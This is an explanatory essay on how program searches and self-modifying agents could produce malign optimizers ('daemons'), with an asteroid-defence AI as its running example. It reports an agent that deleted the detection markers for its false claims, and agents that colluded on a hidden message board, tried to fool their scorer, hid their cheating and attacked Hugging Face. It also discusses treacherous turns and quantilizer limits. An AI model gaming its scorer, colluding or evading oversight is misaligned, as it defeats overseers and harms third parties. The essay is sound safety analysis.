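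Some of EURISKO's designs depended on loopholes in the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave each ship 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

This helps a tournament player but would not help a navy that built the ships. The asteroid AI could make the same mistake as such a navy if its simulator ignored fragments below a certain size. Its search might then favour controllers that break asteroids into pieces just under that size, although none of those controllers was trying to deceive it.

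### Parasites in Tierra

Unlike EURISKO, Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray presented in 1991, had no explicit score. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains that Ray wrote a program that could copy itself, then let a colony of these programs compete for processor time and memory on a virtual machine. Mutations turned some of their descendants into parasites, which Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) describe in *Computational Life* as feeding off other self-copying programs.

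Tierra's parasites were not daemons, because Tierra gave its programs no task and so had no outer objective for a parasite's behaviour to depart from. Programs survived by getting copied, and parasites did this at the expense of other programs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also point out that Tierra's programs had no goals.

Programs in Tierra shared a workspace, and each could read and change nearby memory. If the asteroid AI also tested its controllers in shared memory, one might score well by using another's calculations, then fail when it had to steer an interceptor alone.

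Avida, a similar system, rewards useful work by giving programs extra running time if they perform additional calculations. But a program still has to copy itself to leave descendants, so a controller bred in such a system could be selected partly for its skill at copying, which would not help it protect the Earth.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray supplied Tierra's first self-copying program himself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wanted to know whether such programs could arise from random code, without a designed ancestor and without any objective to select them. Most of their experiments used BFF, a very small programming language in which a program can rewrite itself as it runs. They worked as follows:

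1. Fill a "soup" with 2^17, or 131,072, programs. Each consists of 64 random bytes, and only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions.
2. Pick two programs at random, join them end to end and run the result as a single program. Its instructions can copy or change bytes in either half.
3. Stop when the program ends or reaches a fixed limit, cut it in two and return both halves to the soup.
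4. Repeat, with a low rate of random mutation.

Self-copying programs took over the soup within about 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. To check whether these programs could have been present from the start, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 rounds and found a takeover in only three. Adding one handwritten self-copier to the initial soup raised the takeover rate to 22%. When they turned off mutation and fixed the order in which programs met, about half of the runs still produced a takeover.

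They concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other. Two members of the team later helped to challenge this conclusion in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). The earlier experiments detected self-copiers only once they had spread, but *BFF* used a test that could recognize a single one. This let the researchers compare the soup with a process that generates random programs and never lets them interact.

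| Source of programs | Average number tested before a self-copier appears |
|---|---|
| Interacting programs in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, with the frequencies that the soup tends to write | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful data value made more common | 94,000 |

Replacing whole programs might give the random process an unfair advantage, so they also tried changing only one byte in 200, on average, at each step. With the best mix of bytes, a self-copier appeared after about 1.9 million programs, still sooner than in the soup.

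However, self-copiers could spread only when programs interacted. In the random process, each program changed separately, so a self-copier remained a single program. When Knierim and colleagues prevented programs in some soups from building long sequences out of shorter copied ones, self-copiers still appeared but did not take over.

These self-copiers don't represent a goal or compare ways of achieving one, so they are not optimizers. The experiments are still useful because they measure the share of candidates that have an unwanted property, which nobody has measured for daemons. This share corresponds to e in the formula for selecting a malign candidate. It was one in 29 million when all bytes were equally likely and about 300 times higher, one in 94,000, with the best mix of bytes.

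The choice of language mattered even more. In a version of Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, self-copiers took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared after billions of executions. The shortest self-copier the team wrote in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but no self-copiers arose there either.

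An estimate of how common daemons are means little unless it specifies the programming language and how the candidate programs are generated. In random code, daemons would presumably be much rarer than programs that only copy themselves, because a daemon has to plan as well as survive. But a capable AI would not generate its controllers from random bytes.

### Program search with language models

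In current program searches, a language model usually writes the candidate programs. The model has learned from code written by people, so even its failed attempts tend to resemble working programs.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, is the best-known example. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats. The paper describes this loop as mimicking natural selection. Researchers have used AlphaEvolve to find new mathematical constructions.

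*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct programs with high scores return to the database. AlphaEvolve can also use a program's length and complexity to keep the population varied, not to favour short programs. The paper applies the search to a form of the encryption that Kosoy suggested for containing non-Cartesian daemons, so a program search might help make that defence more practical.

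The main difficulty for AlphaEvolve's users can be writing an evaluator that rewards the right thing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using the system spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting what it rewarded before they could guide it to valid solutions.

These problems fit Wentworth's description of a badly specified question better than they fit the idea of a daemon. They also show that writing a good outer objective can take a lot of work. The asteroid AI would presumably be faster than these experts, but it would have to write a new objective for almost every search.

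### Agents that rewrite themselves

AlphaEvolve typically searches over solutions to a problem, while the Darwin Gödel Machine searches over AI agents, which can plan. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) considered such proofs impossible in practice and replaced them with tests.

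The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system does the following:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be picked, as are those with fewer offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own tests, suggests an improvement and edits its code to create a new agent.
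3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise, the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the system's score on SWE-bench, a set of tasks in changing existing software, rose from 20% to 50%. Its score on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions without self-modification or without the archive did worse.

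The search therefore found better planners by varying only the tools and procedures around a language model that could already plan. The model did the planning, and the search never changed its parameters, so any goal that the model had acquired in training would have been present in the first agent too. The search's prompts also gave every agent the same task of improving at programming.

Sakana AI, where several of the system's developers worked, also reported a separate experiment in which the developers rewarded the system's agents for not making false claims about using their tools. One agent raised its score by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect those claims.

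H59 had likewise improved its score by changing the records. This agent ran on a language model, so it might have made the change because it expected a better score, which would be closer to planning than anything H59 did. But the incident is not evidence that the agent had a goal that lasted beyond the task. An agent that wanted to gain influence later would have had little reason to cheat so visibly.

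Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the method for choosing parents outside the code that agents could modify. This restriction is similar to the protected meta-level that Lenat added to EURISKO, but they plan to relax it in future work. To enter the archive, an agent must be able to produce more agents. A goal that made an agent good at leaving descendants would have an advantage in such a system, even if it did not make the agent better at programming.

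Newer systems allow more self-modification. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the 2026 system Hyperagents lets agents edit the procedure that modifies them, and it improved performance in several fields. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* is subtitled *Evolving Learnable Optimizer from Zero*, so its search is meant to produce optimizers. These would be daemons only if their goals differed from the one that guides the search, but they make it harder to argue that a search over programs will return only passive tools.

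*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on clades (an ancestor and all its descendants). This measure could reward an agent for passing on useful changes even if its own score is poor, but it could also preserve a harmful trait that agents pass on reliably.

Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a software problem. It is one of the closest existing examples of an AI searching over programs at runtime, although it searches for better tools, not new agents. The asteroid AI could improve its telescope software the same way, with little risk of creating a daemon if it kept each tool simple.

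### Programs that fight each other

Core War is a game in which two or more programs, called warriors, run in the same memory and try to make each other crash. The last warrior running wins. Because that memory holds both code and data, a warrior can rewrite itself and its opponents.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a project from Sakana AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used language models to evolve warriors. In each round, the search looked for a warrior that could defeat all the earlier ones. Over time, warriors from separate runs behaved more alike and became more robust against opponents in general.

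The search selected the warriors for destroying other programs, so their doing so matched the outer objective and is not evidence of daemons. The experiment does show that a search can reliably produce effective attackers when attacking scores well. If a flaw in the asteroid AI's tests allowed one controller to improve its ranking by crashing another, a similar search could find controllers that do this even though nobody asked for them.

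The similarity between runs also matters for a proposed safeguard: starting a search from a thousand different points and comparing the results. An unusual controller would stand out, but agreement would be weaker evidence of safety, because separate searches under the same pressure may all arrive at the same harmful strategy. Demski raised a similar doubt about the consensus algorithm.

### How an aim spread among OpenAI's agents

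The most striking recent case involved AI agents rather than a search over programs. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research to study what the agents did and why.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

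The aim behind the attack came from tasks that had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the task requires. An agent with one of these tasks set up the main message board and asked for help. Other agents were in the same position, so they shared an interest in fooling the program that scored them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%.

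Ryan Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation for Redwood Research, writes that the agents developed a general way to cheat within four hours. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers and fail them for cheating, so they spent the following days trying to get around this check. METR believes that OpenAI had never put the check in place and that the original cheat would have worked.

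The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal solutions. Greenblatt likewise says that learning about the scorer was the most common reason they gave for joining. Some were also looking for resources the group could share or solutions to their own tasks.

The aim spread quickly once the board existed. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The agents that accepted its assignments often passed work on to others, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to the coordinator. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside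 their task, but they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

Fortune calls the behaviour an extended form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. This description fits most of what METR found, but it fits less well for agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An agent pursuing only its own score would avoid such risks. However, other agents often recruited these agents when they had little budget left, or told them they had no chance of passing anyway. The recruited agents may therefore have given up very little, so their behaviour is weak evidence that they had adopted the group's success as a lasting goal.

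The agents also made extensive efforts to hide their cheating from the scorer, but Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They began to cheat during the test itself, to get a better score, so the incident was not a treacherous turn.

METR's conclusions rely partly on AI agents, which did much of the reading of about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the attack. METR found that the model made errors and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators.

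OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. According to METR, about 95% of the agents involved ran on this prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

These agents were many copies of two trained models, run by OpenAI, and no outer search had selected them from a population of candidate programs. Their persistence and willingness to cooperate therefore probably came from training. One researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to work with other agents in some situations, but METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

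The incident is better evidence for Redwood Research's concern that copies of a model could spread a bad goal through shared files or messages. Each new agent could pick up the aim from the board, in a way that resembles in-context learning, and act on it without further training. Dai's 2003 proposal to restrict the channels between internal agents now looks more important, but also harder to carry out, because OpenAI had intended these agents to have no channel at all.

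## Whether the risk grows over a long deployment

OpenAI's agents took only days to develop a shared aim and act on it. An asteroid defence AI would work for centuries and run more and more searches over that time. Each search might also become broader, with more candidates examined, or deeper, with a higher bar for accepting a candidate.

### How a small chance adds up

Let h be the chance that a single search leads the AI to install a daemon. If h is the same for every search and the searches are independent, the chance of at least one daemon in N searches is:

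1 − (1 − h)^N

If h, the risk per search, is one in a million, the cumulative risk is about 10% after 100,000 searches and 63% after a million. An AI that searched once a day for 300 years would run about 110,000 searches. At one search an hour, it would run about 2.6 million, and the cumulative risk would be about 93%.

The AI should get better at avoiding daemons with experience, so h may fall. The table compares a constant h with two cases in which h starts much higher, at 1%, and then falls. In the table, t is the number of the search, counting from 1.

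| Searches completed | h stays at one in a million | h is 1% divided by t | h is 1% divided by t² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 7% | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 1 million | 63% | 13% | 1.6% |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | 19% | 1.6% |
| 1 trillion | Almost 100% | 25% | 1.6% |

If h falls as 1/t, the total keeps growing and the chance of at least one daemon eventually approaches certainty. But it would take nearly 10^30 searches to reach 50%, and an AI that searched once a second for 300 years would run fewer than 10^10. If h falls as 1/t², the chances for all searches add up to less than 1.65 times the chance for the first one, however long the AI works.

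Lasting safety therefore requires defences that improve fast enough even as the workload grows. Suppose the chance of a daemon arising in each search falls as 1/t², where t is the AI's age in years, but the number of searches per year grows in proportion to t. The risk per year then falls only as 1/t, and the sum of these yearly risks grows without limit.

Some searches will be much more dangerous than others. Suppose a deployment runs a million searches, and ten of them each have a 10% chance of installing a daemon while the rest have none. The chance of at least one daemon is about 65%, but a test of 1,000 searches picked at random would miss all ten dangerous ones 99% of the time.

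Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied this problem in language models, which may behave well in a few thousand tests and still fail at least once in billions of queries. For each test query, they measured how likely the model was to produce an unwanted answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical, even if it would usually refuse. They then used the ten highest probabilities to forecast the worst query in a much larger set. When they forecast misuse risk at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

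The asteroid AI could do something similar by repeating each of 1,000 test searches many times and recording how often the result was a daemon. However, Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and an AI that works for 300 years will deal with governments and technologies that did not exist when it started. The AI can also count only the daemons it recognizes, so a downstream daemon that behaves well throughout the tests would not change the forecast.

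### Searches that share a cause

A single AI's searches are unlikely to be independent, because many of them use the same methods and computers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI's method for inspecting code has a blind spot, and that one search in 10,000 installs a daemon if the blind spot exists, while none does otherwise. The average chance per search is one in a million, but the chance of at least one daemon in a million searches is only about 1%, compared with 63% if the searches were independent.

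If the blind spot exists, the AI will install about 100 daemons. They may resemble each other, since the same flaw let them all through, and this could help them cooperate.

A clean record is also stronger evidence in this case. After 100,000 searches, an AI with the blind spot would have installed about ten daemons, so if none had appeared, the blind spot would almost certainly not exist. This reasoning works for upstream daemons that cause visible accidents, but not for downstream daemons that are waiting for an opportunity, because a blind spot in the inspection would keep them hidden.

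Shared causes can also make the formula underestimate the risk. The AI might estimate h from its first century of work and then move its tests to new computers that are vulnerable to row-hammer attacks, which would raise the chance for every later search. One daemon could also help others get through, for instance by corrupting the program that tests new controllers. If each daemon leads to 0.5 more on average, the expected total doubles. At 0.9 more, the total is ten times as large, and at one or more, it has no limit.

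### More candidates and a higher bar

A search that examines more candidates is more likely to include a daemon. If one candidate in a billion is a daemon, a search of a million candidates has only a 0.1% chance of including one. A search of ten billion would include about ten on average, and the chance of it including none is about one in 22,000. A search could grow this much during a long deployment. If the AI's computing power doubled every ten years and it used all of the increase to examine more candidates, a search that covered a million at the start would cover about 10^15 after 300 years.

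Examining more candidates doesn't make the AI more likely to choose a malign one if the passing score stays the same and the AI picks at random from those that pass. Examining 1,000 times as many produces about 1,000 times as many malign candidates that pass, but also about 1,000 times as many benign ones. Examining more candidates is dangerous by itself mainly because of non-Cartesian daemons, which can attack the AI's hardware as soon as it runs them in a test, whatever score they get.

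Breadth and depth usually increase together, because when an AI keeps only the best candidate, examining more candidates raises the bar each must clear. A higher bar increases the danger if it eliminates benign candidates faster than malign ones.

It can also leave a daemon with less freedom. In a discussion of Christiano's two kinds of daemon, a commenter imagined a task on which the best system without a daemon is right 97% of the time, while a daemon could be right 99%. The daemon could score 98%, still beat its benign rivals, and use the other 1% of cases to pursue its own goal. Competition from other daemons, or a required score of 99%, would prevent this. Another reader doubted that a downstream daemon would risk giving up that 1%, and expected it to score 99% until it could pursue its goal openly. On that view, requiring a higher score would not prevent a treacherous turn.

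### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Greater depth also changes how a score can mislead the AI. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* describes four forms of it.

The regressional form is the optimizer's curse: the candidates with the highest scores tend to be ones the score overrates. A coach who picks basketball players only by height will be disappointed if they expect the team to be as good as its height suggests. The AI can correct for this if it knows enough about the errors. Suppose true values are nearly always within three points of zero and every score is exactly ten points too high or too low. A score of 11 then almost certainly means a true value of 1, because the alternative is 21. But the correction is often too hard to calculate, and it is only as good as the AI's assumptions about the errors.

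The causal form occurs when the score is correlated with the goal, but raising the score does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a system that rates answers and learns to rate long ones higher because good answers tend to be longer. Selecting for high ratings then produces longer answers that are no better.

In the extremal form, the search moves into a region where the usual relationship no longer holds. The asteroid AI's simulator might be accurate for collisions up to a certain speed, while the controllers with the highest scores all use faster collisions. This shift can happen suddenly, because a weaker search would never have reached those speeds.

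The adversarial form involves an agent that deliberately manipulates the score, as a downstream daemon does.

According to *Embedded Agency*, these forms tend to appear in roughly that order as a search gets more powerful. The adversarial form tends to come last because a search has to be powerful before it finds adversaries at all, and because those adversaries have no reason to start manipulating until the tests are over. A century without a scheming controller is therefore weak evidence that a much deeper search would be safe. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* similarly warns that the patterns it found may break down when models become capable of adversarial strategies, which the models it studied were too weak to use.

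A higher bar does not always make the outcome worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a score as the sum of the goal and an error, and calculate the average value of the goal among candidates that score above a bar, m. Suppose the goal and the error both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances a and b and covariance c, and that a is larger than b. When m is high, the average value of the goal is approximately:

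m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If a is 4, b is 1 and c is 0, this is 0.8m, so the candidates keep improving as the bar rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign", although the score gradually becomes useless for distinguishing between the candidates that pass.

The result is very different if enormous errors are fairly common and tend to occur when the goal's value is low. In one example, the goal's average value is 1 before any selection and falls towards the minimum of 0 as the bar rises. With a bar of 100, the formula gives an average of 0.01 for one distribution of errors and 0.0001 for another. The second has the lighter tail, meaning it produces very large errors less often, but when it does, the goal's value is even more likely to be close to zero.

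A simulator is closer to the benign case if it makes many small, random errors, and closer to the other case if it has a bug that can give a useless controller a practically unlimited score. The AI could look for such bugs before it raises its bar. It would not learn from this how much danger schemers pose, because Majka and El-Mhamdi do not include adversaries in their model.

### Reasons for the risk to fall

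The AI may need fewer blind searches as it learns more. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that if daemons come from searching a huge space and hoping something in it works, it might be better to solve problems "by figuring things out". An AI that fully understood how rubble piles break apart could work out a steering method directly. They then ask how anyone can solve a problem they don't yet know how to solve except by trying things. This question is less serious for asteroids than for governments, because the laws of physics stay the same, while governments will keep creating new problems.

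The AI can also reuse its solutions. Suppose it needs 1,000 controllers a year for 300 years and h is one in a million. If it runs a new search for each controller, the chance of installing at least one daemon is about 26%. If it instead runs a new search for only one controller in 100 and copies the result, the chance falls to about 0.3%, and it can spend 100 times as long inspecting each new controller. However, any daemon it misses will control 100 interceptors instead of one.

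A third reason for optimism is that an AI could store several copies of its goals and use them to correct each other, if it kept those goals in a file completely separate from the rest of its thinking. Suppose each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in any year. Over 300 years, the chance for a single copy would be 26%. If the AI instead kept five independent copies and compared and repaired them every year, at least three would have to become corrupted in the same year to form a majority. The chance of this happening within 300 years is about three in a million.

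In the comments on *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, one commenter imagined an aligned AI that designs a successor with enough error correction to avoid corruption until the end of the universe. A critic replied that this attributed "a magical quality" to error-correcting codes, which don't carry over from one level of a system to another. The critic is right that preserving every bit of a file doesn't guarantee that the system will keep interpreting it the same way. *Embedded Agency* describes a related problem, an "ontological crisis", in which an agent discovers that its goal uses concepts that don't fit the real world. An AI told to protect "people" might have to decide several centuries later whether simulated people count.

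The argument also assumes that the AI's goals are stored in a file separate from everything else, which may not be true of an AI that learned its goals in training. Even if it is true, a daemon that the AI finds by search has its own goal from the start, so it can arise without corrupting the AI's goals. Copies of the file can still give the AI a stable standard for judging its subagents, and reduce the number of daemons that arise because a goal changed when an agent passed it to its subagents.

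### Choosing at random from the best

The AI could also limit the depth of its searches. In 2015, Taylor proposed doing this with a design she called a quantilizer. It starts with a range of actions that its designers trust on average, such as those a person might take, and gives likelier actions more weight. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, f.

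Suppose c is the average harm from an action picked at random from the whole range. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top fraction f of actions is at most 1/f times as likely to pick any given action, so its average harm is at most c/f. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, picking from the top 10% is therefore at most 10 times as harmful on average as picking from the whole range, and picking from the top 1% is at most 100 times as harmful. This holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful.

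If one in a billion of the controllers the AI would generate is malign, the bound gives these limits:

| Fraction kept | Greatest chance of a malign controller in one search | Greatest chance in a million searches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 1% | 1 in 10 million | 10% |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 | No useful limit |
| One in a billion | No useful limit | No useful limit |

These limits hold even if the searches aren't independent, but they require the designers to know how common malign controllers are among the ones the AI generates, and nobody has measured this. *Embedded Agency* raises the same problem by asking where a trusted range would come from. It also warns that making f smaller seems to improve the results while adding to the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails. On a hard task, the top 1% of controllers might all fail, which would give the AI a strong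 reason to make f smaller.

An agent that seeks only a good enough result might get one by building another agent that maximizes without restraint. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if handing over its decisions would be very unusual within its trusted range. For example, the asteroid AI would be unlikely to set up an automated launch authority if the people or programs it took as its model rarely did such things.

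Long deployments are particularly difficult because harm can come from a combination of choices. Taylor considered an agent that plays two games, naming a number between 0 and 1 in each and receiving that number as its score. If it picks at random from the top 12.5% in each game separately, both numbers will be at least 0.875. A harm that happens only when both are that high becomes 64 times as likely as it would be if the agent picked from the full range, even though picking this way in a single game makes any harm at most 8 times as likely. The agent can restore the limit of 8 for the two games together by picking from the top 12.5% of all pairs, but this reduces its average total score from about 1.88 to 1.67.

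Her example of such harm is an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each decision as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million decisions, runs the record as a program. Each trade looks normal, but together the trades could form the code of a hostile AI.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to long series of decisions by assuming that each decision adds its own harm to the total. It gives an algorithm for finding the best policy and shows that this is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The assumption is reasonable for a controller that would do harm by itself, but it excludes Taylor's trading example and would also exclude controllers that are dangerous only when they cooperate.

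A quantilizer may also stop quantilizing over time. *Embedded Agency* points out that it has no special reason to keep choosing this way when it improves itself or builds new agents. An asteroid AI that began with a limit on its searches could lose that limit when it upgrades itself.

### Replacing the AI

In his discussion with Dai, Christiano suggested instead using an AI only briefly before building a completely new one. He was thinking of AIs that people train, and hoped frequent retraining would keep an AI from ever facing situations very unlike those it had trained on. People would train the first AI, and each AI would train the next. He thought people would need to solve alignment only for an AI modestly better than humans at alignment research, and could then leave the problem to that AI. He also said there were many other possible approaches and that this was not the most important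 one.

Replacing the AI with a new one would interrupt a daemon that needs a long time to prepare, such as a controller that spends 32 years working out a password. But the new AI must not inherit the old one's controllers and memory unchecked, so it would either lose some of the old one's experience or have to spend a lot of time inspecting them.

How often to replace the AI depends on how the risk changes with age. Suppose each replacement has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a misaligned AI, and an AI in service for T years has a T² in 100,000 chance of losing control to a daemon, because a daemon needs time to appear and prepare. Over 300 years, the expected number of failures is about 0.3 with a new AI every year, 0.06 with a new one every ten years and 0.9 with no replacement. Frequent replacement can therefore be riskier than occasional replacement. If the risk in service stayed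 the same every year, replacement would only add to the total risk.

Dai doubted that each AI could prepare its successor for the right situations, especially when those situations depended on other agents, who are hard to predict and may be hostile. Christiano replied that an unpredictable situation is not necessarily a problem. An AI that turns malicious only in some new situation must be able to recognize that situation, so the difficult cases are triggers that a trainer can't produce, like the signed edict from the Pope.

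Each replacement also requires an agent to trust a successor whose decisions it can't predict in detail. *Embedded Agency* describes two ways this can go wrong. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning run into logical contradictions, while agents that trust them without a reason may keep putting off a task because they can always do it later. The formal solutions that Demski and Garrabrant knew of in 2019 covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable result rather than the best one. People could examine the asteroid AI's first few replacements, but a century later they might have to rely on an AI's opinion of a successor more capable than itself.
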